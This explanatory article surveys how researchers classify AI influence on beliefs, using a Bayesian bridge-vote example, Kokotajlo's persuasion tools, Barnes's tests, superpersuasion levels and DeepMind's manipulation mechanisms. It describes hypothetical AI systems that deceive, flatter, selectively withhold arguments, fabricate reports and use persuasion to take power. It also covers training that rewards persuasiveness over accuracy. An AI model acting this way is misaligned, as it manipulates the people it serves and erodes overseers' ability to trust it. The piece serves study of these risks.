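# How researchers classify the ways AI can change human beliefs, and what the classifications do to risk estimates

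## What it means to change a belief, and three places where AI can do it

AI systems can change what people believe in several ways. A chatbot can argue with someone. A recommendation system picks the articles a reader sees, an image generator can produce a photograph of something that never happened, and a person who consults an assistant every day can stop checking what it says. Researchers, companies and lawmakers who worry about these effects usually start by sorting them into kinds, though not all in the same way.

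According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on risks from advanced AI, a range of laboratory studies have found that people's beliefs changed measurably after they interacted with AI systems. The systems were often at least as good as non-expert humans at changing minds. Much of this influence is harmless or useful, as when a chatbot clears up a misunderstanding about the greenhouse effect. So it helps to define a change of belief before asking which changes are bad.

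### Belief as a degree of confidence

Belief need not be all or nothing. A person can be nearly sure that a train will come and only fairly confident that it will come on time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* these strengths of belief go by the name of credences, and Bayes' rule describes how they ought to move when evidence arrives. The rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 that something is true mean one chance in five, or 20%. In that form the rule is a single multiplication:

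**new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence**

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely it is to turn up if the belief is true than if the belief is false.

Suppose a town is about to vote on borrowing money to replace an old bridge, and one voter puts the odds that the bridge is unsafe at 1 to 4. She then reads an inspection report that mentions cracks. If inspectors report cracks in 60% of unsafe bridges and 20% of safe ones, the strength of the report is 60 divided by 20, or 3. Multiplying her odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. (The odds come from a medical example in Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, where a positive test raises the chance of a disease by the same amount.) Only the ratio matters, so rates of 90% and 30% would have changed her belief by the same amount. A report of no cracks is also evidence. With the original rates,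 40% of unsafe bridges and 80% of safe ones get such a report, so its strength is one half, and it would have lowered her odds to 1 to 8, or about 11%.

Voters do not do this calculation. A standard objection in philosophy is that the rule is too demanding for people, who do not have exact credences or see every logical consequence of what they know. The rule still helps show where beliefs can be influenced, because the multiplication has separate parts and an outside party can interfere with each of them.

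### Argument: how the voter weighs what she knows

The voter has walked past rust stains on the bridge for years and given them a strength of 1, which leaves her odds unchanged. A chatbot now explains that such stains appear when water has reached the steel inside the concrete, and that they are three times as common on failing bridges as on sound ones. If she accepts this, her estimate rises to 43% because she gives more weight to stains she already knew about, even though she has learned nothing new about this particular bridge.

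It can be reasonable to change a belief without making a new observation. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory, though he had observed nothing new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the case as a difficulty for Bayes' rule, which as usually read allows no change of confidence without new evidence. An ideal reasoner would have seen the connection at once, but real people have not worked through everything they know, so an argument can move them toward the truth or away from it.

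In *Using Models to Persuade*, the economists Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) modelled persuaders who can only propose a reading of data that the audience already has. They assume that people find a reading more compelling the better it explains the data, which limits what a persuader can achieve. In the bridge example, suppose a campaigner tells the voter that stains are certain on an unsafe bridge and have only a 1 in 16 chance of appearing on a safe one. If she accepts this, her belief that the bridge is unsafe rises from 20% to 80%. But on the campaigner's account, the overall chance of seeing stains was only 25%. A rival says that every bridge over a river rusts, which would make the stains certain. The rival's account fits the data better and leaves her belief at 20%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that competition between persuaders tends to neutralise the data. This is not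 reassuring, because they also find that a wrong reading often beats the true one when the true one fits poorly. They also find that a persuader with many listeners does better with private, tailored messages than with one public message, and a chatbot holds every conversation separately.

### Selective presentation: which evidence reaches her

Now suppose the town has four inspection reports on file, two that mention cracks and two that are clean. If the voter reads all four, and the inspections were independent of one another, her odds that the bridge is unsafe are 1 to 4, times 3, times 3, times one half, times one half, which is 9 to 16, or 36%. If an AI search tool shows her only the two that mention cracks, her odds are 9 to 4, or 69%. Both reports are genuine, and she weighs each one correctly. But if she votes for a new bridge whenever she thinks the old one is more likely than not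 to be unsafe, the tool's selection changes her vote.

She can defend herself to some extent if she knows that someone is selecting what she sees. Economists study this as Bayesian persuasion, which *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) applies to AI. A sender controls what information a receiver gets, and the receiver updates correctly on it. Because she updates correctly, her possible later beliefs must average out to her starting belief, so the sender cannot push her in one direction on average. The sender can still gain by arranging when her confidence rises and falls.

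Choosing what to show is also an ordinary part of life. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard* (2024) gives the example of an employer who asks for no more than three letters of recommendation. The paper groups selective disclosure and the framing of public facts as "informational persuasion", although the odds form separates them. One reason to group them is that a lawyer or a chatbot will normally do both together. The paper's main theorem is that informational persuasion is NP-complete, a label for problems whose solutions are quick to check but which no known method solves quickly in every case. If that carries over to real conversations, a listener will find it much easier to accept a ready-made story than to work out a better one.

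### Control of perception: what she takes the evidence to be

Someone sends the voter an AI-generated photograph of a wide crack in the bridge. She weighs it sensibly, and nobody has hidden anything from her, but she still ends up with a false belief because the crack doesn't exist.

In December 2025, after a magnitude 3.3 earthquake in northwest England, a picture of severe damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. The track operator, Network Rail, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, and 32 services ran late (1News, *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*, 2025). The bridge was fine, and the picture was a suspected AI fake. Quite possibly, nobody at Network Rail thought the bridge was probably broken. A railway should stop trains for even a small chance of collapse, so the picture could have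 caused all the delays by making a collapse seem only slightly more likely. The size of a change in belief can therefore be a poor guide to the harm that follows.

A few months earlier, an image of a collapsed bridge had circulated in Queensland, also after an earthquake. In *Shaky claims about 'collapsed' Qld bridge spread after quake*, a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, Wise (2025) pointed to a flood webcam that showed the bridge still standing. This second view of the same spot settled the matter better than careful thought about the image could have.

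Whether a fake photograph belongs in this category or works more like an argument depends partly on the viewer. Suppose photographs like the one the voter received turn up for half of all cracked bridges and, while faking is difficult, for 1% of sound ones. The photograph then has a strength of 50 and raises her confidence to 93%. If faking becomes easy and such pictures circulate for about a quarter of all sound bridges, the strength falls to 2, and a careful voter should go no higher than 33%. A voter who reasons like this weighs the picture as weak evidence of unknown origin, whereas a more trusting viewer would think she had seen the crack itself. The careful voter will hardly be moved by a genuine photograph either.

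A message can also change a belief through memory. *Memory Manipulation* (2026) models a politician who either shows a voter evidence or tells a story that brings back certain memories. The model expresses her confidence as the logarithm of the odds, so that the strengths of different pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying. After a story, her confidence depends on the memories she recalls, a correction for how easily each kind of memory comes back, and what she infers from the politician's choice not to show evidence. For example, if he tells a moving story about a childhood crossing when he could have quoted an inspection, she learns something from the omission. One message can therefore affect both what she remembers and how she weighs the evidence.

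Some influence bypasses the rule. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) repeat an older distinction from psychology between an opinion, a person's usual answer to a question, and an attitude, an inclination to approach or avoid something. The voter might still say "20%" but vote for a new bridge because she has come to fear the old one. Burtell and Woodside think the most dangerous effects of persuasion often come through attitudes, because attitudes are closer to action.

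### The words writers use

The vocabulary for judging influence cuts across the three categories.

| Term | Meaning | In the bridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Any effect of one agent on another's beliefs, attitudes or choices | All the cases below |
| Persuasion | Influence through communication that the recipient thinks about, whether the content is sound or not | A chatbot discusses the bridge with the voter |
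| Rational persuasion | Persuasion by relevant facts, evidence and sound reasoning that the recipient can inspect | It gives her all four reports and explains how it weighs them |
| Manipulation | Influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides, often covertly | It picks up that she has a fear of drowning and keeps returning to the river |
| Deception | Causing someone to hold a false belief; many definitions also require intent | It shows her a forged photograph |
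| Coercion | Pressure by threat or force | Her employer will dismiss her unless she votes yes |

Writers arrange these terms differently. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots), treats rational persuasion and manipulation as types of persuasion, deception as a type of manipulation, and coercion as a more direct form of influence outside persuasion. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which tests AI agents on one another, puts persuasion, deception and coercion side by side, according to how each one shapes a decision. The first scheme fits forgeries a little awkwardly, because a good enough fake would fool an attentive person with no particular weakness, and it is odd to call that exploiting a vulnerability.

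Definitions of manipulation also differ in emphasis. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasises vulnerabilities in judgment, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasises a lack of full awareness or consent. Philosophers have not settled how to define manipulation either. The disagreement matters when facts are used selectively, which is Jones and Bergen's example of a case where there may be no bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion.

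Researchers disagree about whether a language model can have intent, so Jones and Bergen count any inducing of false beliefs as deception, which they admit is broader than ordinary usage. They add a narrower category, "strategic deception", for a system that can produce true output but selectively produces false output when its instructions or rewards favour it.

### Mechanism, medium, intention and harm

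A mechanism is the causal process by which an influence changes a belief. It is easy to confuse with three other things.

The same medium can change beliefs through different mechanisms. A video can present an argument, a slanted selection of true footage or a forgery, so the terms "deepfakes" and "chatbots" don't identify mechanisms.

AI can change a person's belief whether or not anyone intended it to. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a voter that engineers condemned a bridge last spring. A campaign may have instructed it to, which is misuse. The system may have learned in training to pursue an aim its developers never wanted, which researchers call misalignment. Or it may have made the claim up, as language models sometimes do. The voter's belief changes by the same amount in all three cases. Burtell and Woodside describe a real case in which the developer didn't intend to persuade. In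 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient while he was testing it.

The harm comes after the belief has changed. Someone fooled by a forged voice on the telephone may lose her savings, and a candidate may lose an election if the same technique is used in the week before the vote. Burtell and Woodside go further and warn that pervasive, highly persuasive AI could contribute to humans losing control over the future.

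Published classifications often mix these. A table of "manipulation mechanisms" in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) lists the exploitation of cognitive biases, which is a weakness in the audience, beside algorithmic personalisation, which is a technique, and AI that poses as human participants, which is a false identity. A fake commenter whose personalised message plays on a bias would belong in all three rows. Jones and Bergen's list of mechanisms includes persuasive language in the training data, low cost, personalisation and hallucination. The list is a reasonable answer to the question in their heading, which is why language models might be persuasive, but low cost affects how many attempts people can afford to make, not whether an attempt changes anyone's mind.

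Incident records tend to leave out the mechanism. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the Lancaster picture, *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025), files the case by industry, type of harm, severity and the AI system's task ("content generation"). None of these fields records how the picture influenced the people who saw it. The case is classified as an incident in most of the machine-written notes under the entry, but not in the note on the BBC's article, on the grounds that the AI in that story was a chatbot that helped to analyse the hoax.

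### Why a risk analyst would sort by mechanism

Jones and Bergen review mechanisms to make the reasons for concern concrete, identify which capabilities to test, and guide countermeasures. The bridge shows why these might differ from one category to the next.

An experimenter can measure the effect of an argument by asking people how confident they are before and after a conversation. A transcript is not enough to detect selective presentation, because every sentence in it may be true, so someone has to compare it with the full file of reports. Deception takes separate abilities. According to *Inter-Agent Influence*, a deceiver has to identify what the target cannot check and then keep a false story consistent, so a model's score on honest debate may not reveal much about its skill at deception.

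The defences also differ. A webcam can show that a collapse was faked, but it doesn't help with two missing inspection reports. A rule that chatbots must state only true things would have prevented the invented claim about the engineers, but it would still have allowed the selective search tool.

Forecasts may also differ depending on how AI changes beliefs. Jones and Bergen take seriously the possibility that language models will add little to the persuasion already in the world, because advertisers and campaigners have long refined their methods and because messages on opposite sides may cancel out. This reasoning is plausible for arguments but much weaker for forged photographs, since an opposing forgery would not have restarted the trains in Lancaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three things that could make AI content more persuasive: better capabilities, users' growing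 dependence on the systems, and training on user feedback. An analyst who tracked only capabilities would miss the growing influence of a chatbot that argued no better than last year's but had many more people relying on it.

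## Persuasion tools and "superpersuasion": groupings made for catastrophic scenarios

Several groupings come from people who worry that AI systems could take control from humans, or that a bad set of ideas could spread and become permanent. They think more about what happens to a society when people's minds become easier to change than about how one voter changes her mind.

### Six tools

In a 2020 post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described six "persuasion tools". Political campaigns were already using weak forms of some of them.

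| Tool | What it does | Nearest basic category |
|---|---|---|
| Analyser | Tests messages on audiences, then uses the results to write and target propaganda | Mostly argument, though it can sharpen any message |
| Feeder | Decides which news items and search results reach people | Selective presentation |
| Chatbot | Talks to people directly, after training to hold their attention or change their views | Argument |
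| Coach | Follows a conversation and tells a human persuader what to say next | Argument, in a human voice |
| Drug | Makes the target more suggestible before the persuader asks for something | Control of perception, in the wide sense that covers how the mind processes what it takes in |
| "Imperius Curse" | An input that makes its target agree to a request or switch sides | Control of perception, probably only where the target is an AI |

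The last tool is named after a spell in the Harry Potter books that forces people to obey. The idea comes from adversarial examples, inputs that look harmless to a person but make an AI model go wrong. An attacker who steals a copy of an AI can try inputs on it until one works. Nobody can copy a person and test inputs this way, and Kokotajlo presumed that the tool would fail on humans.

This is a list of products, so it fits the basic categories loosely. An analyser doesn't change anyone's mind by itself but makes other forms of influence work better. The coach combines three of the other tools, and the drug might be useless without a coach or a chatbot to exploit the suggestible state. Kokotajlo also thought some tools mattered more than others. He was fairly sure that slanted reporting did more damage than fake news, which would make the feeder a more serious problem than its name suggests.

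Kokotajlo expected the tools to improve mainly because they depend on big data and AI, which were both advancing quickly. He also saw a lot of room for improvement, because human persuaders have never had enough data to refine their trickier methods. In his example, which uses made-up figures, a certain kind of person usually gets flustered when asked to justify a prejudice against machine consciousness. If the speaker then sympathises and changes the subject, half of these people will go along with an argument for machine rights a week later, compared with 10% otherwise. No salesman has enough similar conversations to discover a pattern like that, but a system with access to millions of them might.

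Kokotajlo expected slow progress, better defences and a moderate decline in how well people reason together, rather than AI propaganda that drives the world insane. But he thought a moderate decline would be bad enough, because a society that reasons worse is worse at noticing and solving its problems, including keeping AI safe, and more prone to wars and revolutions. In his view, a decline limited to the small community of people working on AI risk would do nearly as much harm. It may also become too late to prevent a disaster well before the disaster happens, so anything that slows people's reactions uses up time they need.

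Small advantages can also compound. Kokotajlo thought an analyser that made a campaign's ideas replicate 10% better would be a big deal. If two ideas start out equally common and one gains 10% on the other in every round of retelling, it will be about 2.6 times as common after ten rounds and nearly seven times as common after twenty, assuming nothing counteracts the advantage. If every side had equally good tools, the advantage might vanish, but Kokotajlo expected large movements to have better tools than small ones because they would have more money and data. He also expected people to use the tools on themselves to strengthen beliefs they already held.

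One reader answered that writing and radio also began as instruments of propaganda and became more truthful as more people contributed. Kokotajlo thought this kind of correction worked in science and sports betting, where claims are eventually tested against reality, but he saw little sign of it in religion or politics. Another reader pointed out that the argument applied to more than AI persuasion, since anything that changes how people deliberate, including better schooling, will change which values win. This reader suggested watching whether persuasion improves faster than the other skills that shape the future. Kokotajlo agreed that the underlying problem was how ideologies compete.

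The weakest part of the argument is its evidence. Kokotajlo labelled the post speculation, and his claim that collective reasoning had got worse over the previous decade was an impression he didn't support with measurements. He gave a 5% chance that the problem mattered more than aligning AI with human intentions.

### Barnes on strangers, companions and assistants

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes (2021) started from the view that people had probably exaggerated the effects of persuasion through social media. Only about 5% of Americans switched their political leaning from one main party to the other between 2011 and 2017. The propaganda studies she found reported small effects, such as one or two percentage points of vote share, although most involved small doses, such as a few minutes of television a week.

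She also offered an evolutionary reason why people should be hard to persuade. Our ancestors had an advantage if they could manipulate others and avoid being manipulated. If a few well-chosen words from a stranger could reliably make people act against their own interests, someone would have exploited the weakness long ago, and selection would have tended to remove it. The CIA looked for such weaknesses in its MKUltra programme and had little success, though Barnes's impression was that the agency did not run the research very carefully.

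The argument applies to short exchanges with people one has no reason to trust, and much less to the influence of friends, spouses and teachers, which is probably far larger. According to Barnes, the supply of personal attention limits persuasion today. A campaign can't give every voter a witty friend who is free every evening, but an AI company might be able to. So an AI with only ordinary human charm could have a large effect if people spent enough time with it.

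Barnes turned this into three tests. An AI would pass each test if it worked on about half of the people who tried it.

- **Highly competent persuasion.** People talk to an AI with a charming animated face. They know that it may lie and can show them fake videos, yet they come away trusting it more than their other sources, at least for the next few days.
- **Companion.** After some months people have an emotional bond with an AI made for them, and it affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would.
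- **Assistant.** An AI is so reliable on things people can check that they also believe it on things they can't, and they let it filter their news.

A few days of trust at a time is enough for the first test, if people come back before the effect wears off. Skill in argument is not central to the second test, which relies on attachment, or to the third, which relies on a good track record combined with selective presentation.

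For each test, Barnes estimated the chance that it would become technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could make long-range strategic plans. She gave 15% for the first and 30% for each of the others, and described the numbers as very made up. The estimates depend heavily on the time limit, so they don't measure how likely persuasive AI is to arrive at all. Barnes thinks that once AI can plan strategically at a superhuman level, the main worry should be AI that seeks power, with manipulation as one of its methods.

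Barnes's main route to catastrophe is competition between ideologies. Many movements would like to keep their members for life and convert everyone else, but children drift away and converts distort the message. Persuasive AI could prevent much of these losses and distortions, which would favour the movements that spread themselves most aggressively, whether or not their beliefs were true. People who feared a rival's AI would then keep themselves and their children away from outside material. In the extreme case, the result is stable authoritarian rule, or isolated groups that can no longer cooperate in handling dangerous technology.

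Ordinary commercial training can also produce a persuasive AI system, even if nobody intends to build one. Companies train AI systems on customer feedback, and customers tend to like hearing that they are right. Asking people whether an explanation convinced them is also cheaper than finding an expert to judge whether it was correct, so training can reward persuasiveness over accuracy. Attempts to prevent this may cause a milder version of the same harm, because a company that trains its model to be truthful has to decide what counts as true and may entrench its own mistakes.

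Barnes guessed that the persuasion problem, considered apart from the alignment problem, was about ten times smaller than the standard scenarios in which AI escapes human control. She added that it might be equally reasonable to say that a quarter of those scenarios involve society-wide persuasion and nearly all involve some deception. These statements are compatible because the first excludes risk from misaligned AI, while the second includes persuasion wherever it occurs. But a reader who saw only the first would think persuasion matters much less than a reader who saw only the second.

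A reader of Barnes's post complained that even her moderate tests were too exotic. The reader described an alternative in which AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubles the effect of each hour people spend on slanted media, but nobody falls in love with a chatbot and the technology looks much like it did in 2021. The reader considered such a world very dangerous, but someone watching for the three tests would miss it.

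### A scale of strength

*Levels of Superpersuasion*, a 2026 post on LessWrong (a forum popular with AI safety researchers), ranks persuasion by strength instead. It starts with an AI "in a box", which can affect the world only through text or sound.

| Level | What the AI can do | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuade people of some things, but less well than a friend or a decent salesman | None; the author thinks AI is already here |
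| 2. Ordinary human | Match a determined friend or the best salesman at a local car dealership | Much human persuasion is an exchange, and a boxed AI has no money, status or company to offer |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history and give people new goals in life | Famous leaders owed much to their circumstances |
| 4a. Charismatic leader at scale | Do the same to a great many people at once, with a message fitted to each | Around 100 audience profiles may work nearly as well as full personalisation |
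| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means nobody understands | Hypnosis seems to need a willing subject, and may be no more than playing along |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Make a person do anything the body is capable of | See below |

The author would be surprised by anything above level 4a, arguing that intelligence can't always make up for a limited channel of communication. A superhuman chess program that starts with half its pieces will lose to a mediocre player. Similarly, an AI might need only five minutes to convince someone that 2 + 2 = 4, but 500 words are unlikely to be enough to talk anyone into killing their grandmother, however clever the writer.

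Level 5 is possible in principle, because any action a person can perform must have some brain state that would produce it. The AI would have to identify that state and bring it about using only words or sounds. Scientists have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they did so by putting light-sensitive proteins into the brain and shining light directly on it. A seizure is also a breakdown, which is probably much easier to cause than a purposeful act like walking across a room and picking something up.

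The author gives three reasons why the AI might fail. Behaviour, like the weather, may be too chaotic to steer for long. Simulating a brain well enough to predict it may take more computation than anyone will ever have. And a conversation may carry too little information, both out of the brain and into it. Similarly, two computers can show identical screens while one runs Windows and the other Linux. An attack designed for one will usually fail on the other, and someone who sees only the screen can't tell which attack to use.

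These are good reasons to doubt level 5, and perhaps 4b. They matter less at the lower levels, because an assistant that someone consults every day for a year gets far more than 500 words and learns a good deal about the person. It is also doubtful whether level 5 belongs on the same scale as the others. *Inter-Agent Influence* defines influence as working through the target's reasoning and decisions rather than physically forcing a change, and a noise that made someone's arm move would be closer to force.

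The case for the middle levels also relies on routes to influence that don't depend on eloquence. To show how an AI might reach level 3, the author suggests that it could run a company or a government better than any human, or that people could come to treat it as a trusted adviser, as many already seem to do. Two people could therefore agree that level 3 is coming but look for different warning signs, one in the AI's speeches and the other in how many decisions people hand over to it.

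The upper levels may not matter much. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another 2026 post, argues that an AI slightly better than the best humans could take power, because human leaders such as Lenin and Napoleon have already gained control of whole states. An AI could also back several ambitious people at once and put more effort behind whoever made progress. The post responds to its author's friend, who thinks that societies, unlike software, notice new tricks and adapt to them.

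*Levels of Superpersuasion* interprets the same history differently. Rasputin gained his hold over the Russian imperial couple largely because they believed he could heal their son, and other people at court saw what was happening and murdered him. On that view, a great persuader is partly a product of circumstances that nobody can create at will. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that an AI can wait for a crisis, as Lenin did, or help to cause one, and that it can keep trying after many failures. That seems right, but each failed proxy also gives the authorities a chance to discover who is behind the others.

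### One word for bribery, blackmail and conversation

Some of this disagreement is about the word "superpersuasion". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote an essay in 2026, *The Three AI Pills*, on how seriously different people take the future of AI, with persuasion as a worked example. In a debate over the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, he thought it obvious that by 2035 an AI would persuade considerably better than any human with similar tools. If nothing else worked, it could talk through a human's earpiece. (This is Kokotajlo's coach.)

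One of his readers had been convinced for a year and a half that superpersuasion made no sense unless people meant hypnosis and drugs. Then a friend explained that they did mean those, as well as blackmail, bribery and deception. The reader had been picturing ordinary talk, "but magically I agree with the AI". The reader concluded that the word is accurate but self-defeating, because it suggests much less to most people than to those who use it professionally.

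The difference affects what would count as evidence. Bribery and blackmail can work on someone whose beliefs are accurate. An official who takes a bribe may know who is paying and why, so an experiment that measures opinions before and after a conversation would find no change. Coercion, which *Inter-Agent Influence* separates from persuasion, can even work on AI systems. They may not suffer, but they can be threatened because they depend on tools and on completing their tasks.

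At the other end, some writers use "superpersuasion" for a measured and fairly modest advantage. Import AI (2025), a newsletter about AI research, used the word in a headline. A year later, Clark (2026) used it again in *Import AI 462* for experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans about policy issues and charitable giving. This result would put AI above level 1 on the scale, at least for these tasks, but it is little evidence about whether an AI could persuade a soldier to join a coup.

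Mowshowitz thinks the most common mistake is to go from "there is a limit" to "we are near the limit". Someone argues that no AI could persuade every person of every claim, which is probably true, and then concludes that AI will persuade about as well as people do. An exchange he quotes shows how much a prediction can depend on what someone imagines the AI doing. The policy writer Dean Ball was asked whether a superpersuasive AI could get a high-speed railway built between San Francisco and Los Angeles within ten years for less than $50 billion. He said no, imagining an AI that reforms an environmental law and steers the money through the state's bureaucracy. Mowshowitz said yes, though the AI would have to take over the government of California.

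Another reader defended superpersuasion even in the narrow sense of persuasion by talk alone. Salesmen, politicians and cult leaders do sometimes have a seemingly magical effect on people, each with a different part of the public. Suppose that ten persuaders can each win over a different tenth of the population. A system that could imitate all ten, and knew which one to imitate for each listener, would win over everybody using only techniques that humans had already used. This is a strong argument that a system could be more persuasive than any single human. But it depends on the system being able to tell which approach will work on whom, and on the approach still working when copied. The second condition may not hold for cult leaders, who use isolation and group pressure as well as words.

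A third reader doubted that AI companies could train such a system, because training a skill requires a way to score it, and there is no easy way to score whether an answer really changed someone's mind. This reader saw no progress in magical talk since GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and thought people had become warier as they learned to recognise AI writing.

Barnes had argued nearly the opposite. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who report their opinions afterwards, and advertisers routinely compare versions of their messages. But she conceded that what people say straight after a conversation is a poor guide to what they will believe and do later, and that data on lasting change is harder to collect. The two positions are fairly compatible. Companies can train AI for whatever they can measure within minutes, so it should get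 better at winning immediate agreement before it gets better at changing what people believe and do in the long run. If people used AI companions and assistants constantly, the objection would be weaker, because a company could see what its users do months later.

The opposite worry is that the word covers too much. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* (2026) describes a hypothetical politician whose AI wants her to distrust a longtime adviser. The AI has been right before, including once when she ignored it and her state paid $40 million for emergency repairs. It tells her the adviser is secretly undermining her. Her chief of staff has also mentioned the adviser's absences, and a think tank report fabricated by an AI criticises his past advice. When she asks her AI to defend him, it gives her the weakest arguments available. None of this makes her suspicious of the AI, because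 it has often told her surprising things that turned out to be true.

A critic replied that politicians already deal with biased experts, and that democracies have survived this. The post's author expected AI advisers to be harder to contain, because they would also summarise the documents and conversations from which a politician might learn that they were wrong. The critic accepted that the temptation to follow a very competent AI would be strong, but considered this deference rather than persuasion because it hardly depended on persuasive skill. That objection seems correct. A company that found its model's arguments mediocre would still know almost nothing about whether politicians would defer to it.

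### Believing too much, believing too little, and being wrong in good faith

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, is about a period in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade. They expect "epistemic disruption" to be one of the challenges. Like most of these writers, they fear that people will believe too much, because anyone could recruit the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers, lobbyists and marketers for even the wildest falsehood. They also fear that people who know this will stop listening to arguments altogether.

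The second failure could be harmful in such a decade because some of the strange new claims would be true. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare these claims to the theory of evolution and the discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun, which upset the societies that first heard them. If AI research made a discovery that important, a wary public might dismiss it as another clever argument from a machine. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that ignoring important new ideas may be a bigger risk than the upheaval of accepting them. On balance, they still expect AI to improve human reasoning, partly through better fact-checking and forecasting.

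Guarding against one of these failures can make the other more likely. The voter in the bridge example could protect herself from every misleading chatbot by giving all AI arguments a strength of 1, which would leave her odds unchanged, but she would also learn nothing from the chatbot that was right about the rust. A campaign that teaches people to distrust AI would look like a success in any study that counted only the false beliefs it prevented. The voter needs to tell good arguments from bad ones, for example by checking whether the AI has a long public record of correct forecasts. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that trust earned on questions with clear answers will carry over to harder ones. Barnes's assistant earns its influence in the same way, so the safety of this method depends on the AI being honest about questions nobody can check.

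A post on the Effective Altruism Forum describes how an AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone could still persuade people of mistaken ethical views. Suppose a company wants its model to be better at moral philosophy and asks professional philosophers to grade its arguments. The philosophers have no agreed way to check which arguments are correct, so they reward the ones that convince them. After enough rounds, the model may be superb at convincing philosophers but no better at ethics. If people then reorganised society around its conclusions, they could make a permanent mistake despite everyone's good intentions. A reader of Barnes's post had already identified philosophy as the field with the widest gap between how easily persuasiveness and correctness can be judged. Asking people whether an argument persuaded them is as easy there as in any other field, but it is much harder to say what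 would make the argument correct.

Most definitions would count this as rational persuasion, because it involves no forged photograph or hidden report and the model's reasoning is open to inspection. The post's author suggests a possible remedy, which is to train the model on questions that have provable answers and penalise it whenever it persuades people of a wrong one. The hope is that the model would learn a general habit of being convincing only when it is right, and keep that habit in ethics, where no one can check its answers. The author doubts that this would work and isn't sure whether it would lower or raise the risk.

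## Google DeepMind's map of persuasion mechanisms and its test

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sorts persuasive AI by how it works on people, whereas Kokotajlo sorted it by product and *Levels of Superpersuasion* ranked it by strength. Most of the team were at Google DeepMind, and they wanted a scheme that developers could use to find and reduce harmful persuasion in their own models. Two years later, an overlapping team tested part of the scheme on 10,101 people.

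### Two kinds of persuasion and two kinds of harm

Like Jones and Bergen, El-Sayed and colleagues divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. They call an output manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce what someone believes, wants or does by exploiting mental biases and shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. It must also be likely to damage the person's autonomy or the quality of their decisions. A fitness coach who cites sound research and also shames a client about her body uses both kinds of persuasion, and El-Sayed and colleagues accept that the two are hard to separate in practice.

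They also distinguish process harm, which comes from the way someone was influenced, from outcome harm, which comes from what happened afterward. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm. For example, an AI might give a user good reasons to eat better, and the user might then develop an eating disorder. Manipulation always does some process harm, even to people who end up better off.

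El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm, partly because AI companies already had rules about outcomes, such as bans on content that encourages self-harm. Outcomes also depend on the listener. Advice to count calories may help one person but endanger another who is already underweight, whereas gaslighting (making people doubt their own sense of reality) is objectionable whoever the target is. They also expected process harm to lead to outcome harm, since people who can't think clearly about a choice are more likely to choose badly. The 2026 experiment provides direct evidence about this expectation.

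### The six mechanisms

The map links each mechanism to features that a developer could look for in a model. It also ranks the mechanisms by how likely they are to cause process harm.

| Mechanism | What happens to the person | Some of the model features | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Forms a false belief about the world or about the system | Realistic synthetic images or voices without a label, posing as a human, false authority | Higher |
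| Manipulative strategies | Gives way to pressure or strong emotion | Fearmongering, gaslighting, scapegoating, threats, empty promises, claims about what everyone else thinks | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Attributes human traits to the system | Saying "I" and "me", a human name or job title, simulated feelings | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Comes to like the system or depend on it | Politeness, flattery, mirroring, agreeing with whatever the user thinks | Intermediate |
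| Alteration of the choice environment | Chooses differently because of how the options appear | Defaults, decoy options, framing as a gain or a loss, cherry-picking | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Finds the message more relevant | Remembering earlier conversations, adapting to views, mood or personality | Lower |

Personalisation comes last because it can serve honest persuasion. There is nothing wrong with telling someone in a hurry that the train is fast, and someone worried about carbon emissions that it is clean. But personalisation can also help a system target its fearmongering at anxious people. El-Sayed and colleagues say that the actual risk probably depends on the combination of features, and that their ordering is inexact.

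The Google DeepMind researchers describe their map as an incomplete starting point. There are too many possible mechanisms, and too little research on them, for anyone to write a full list. The researchers included mechanisms with a clear link to persuasion in existing studies, many of which are about robots, older computer programs or people persuading people. The map therefore covers what researchers have already studied, and would omit any new technique that a model found during training.

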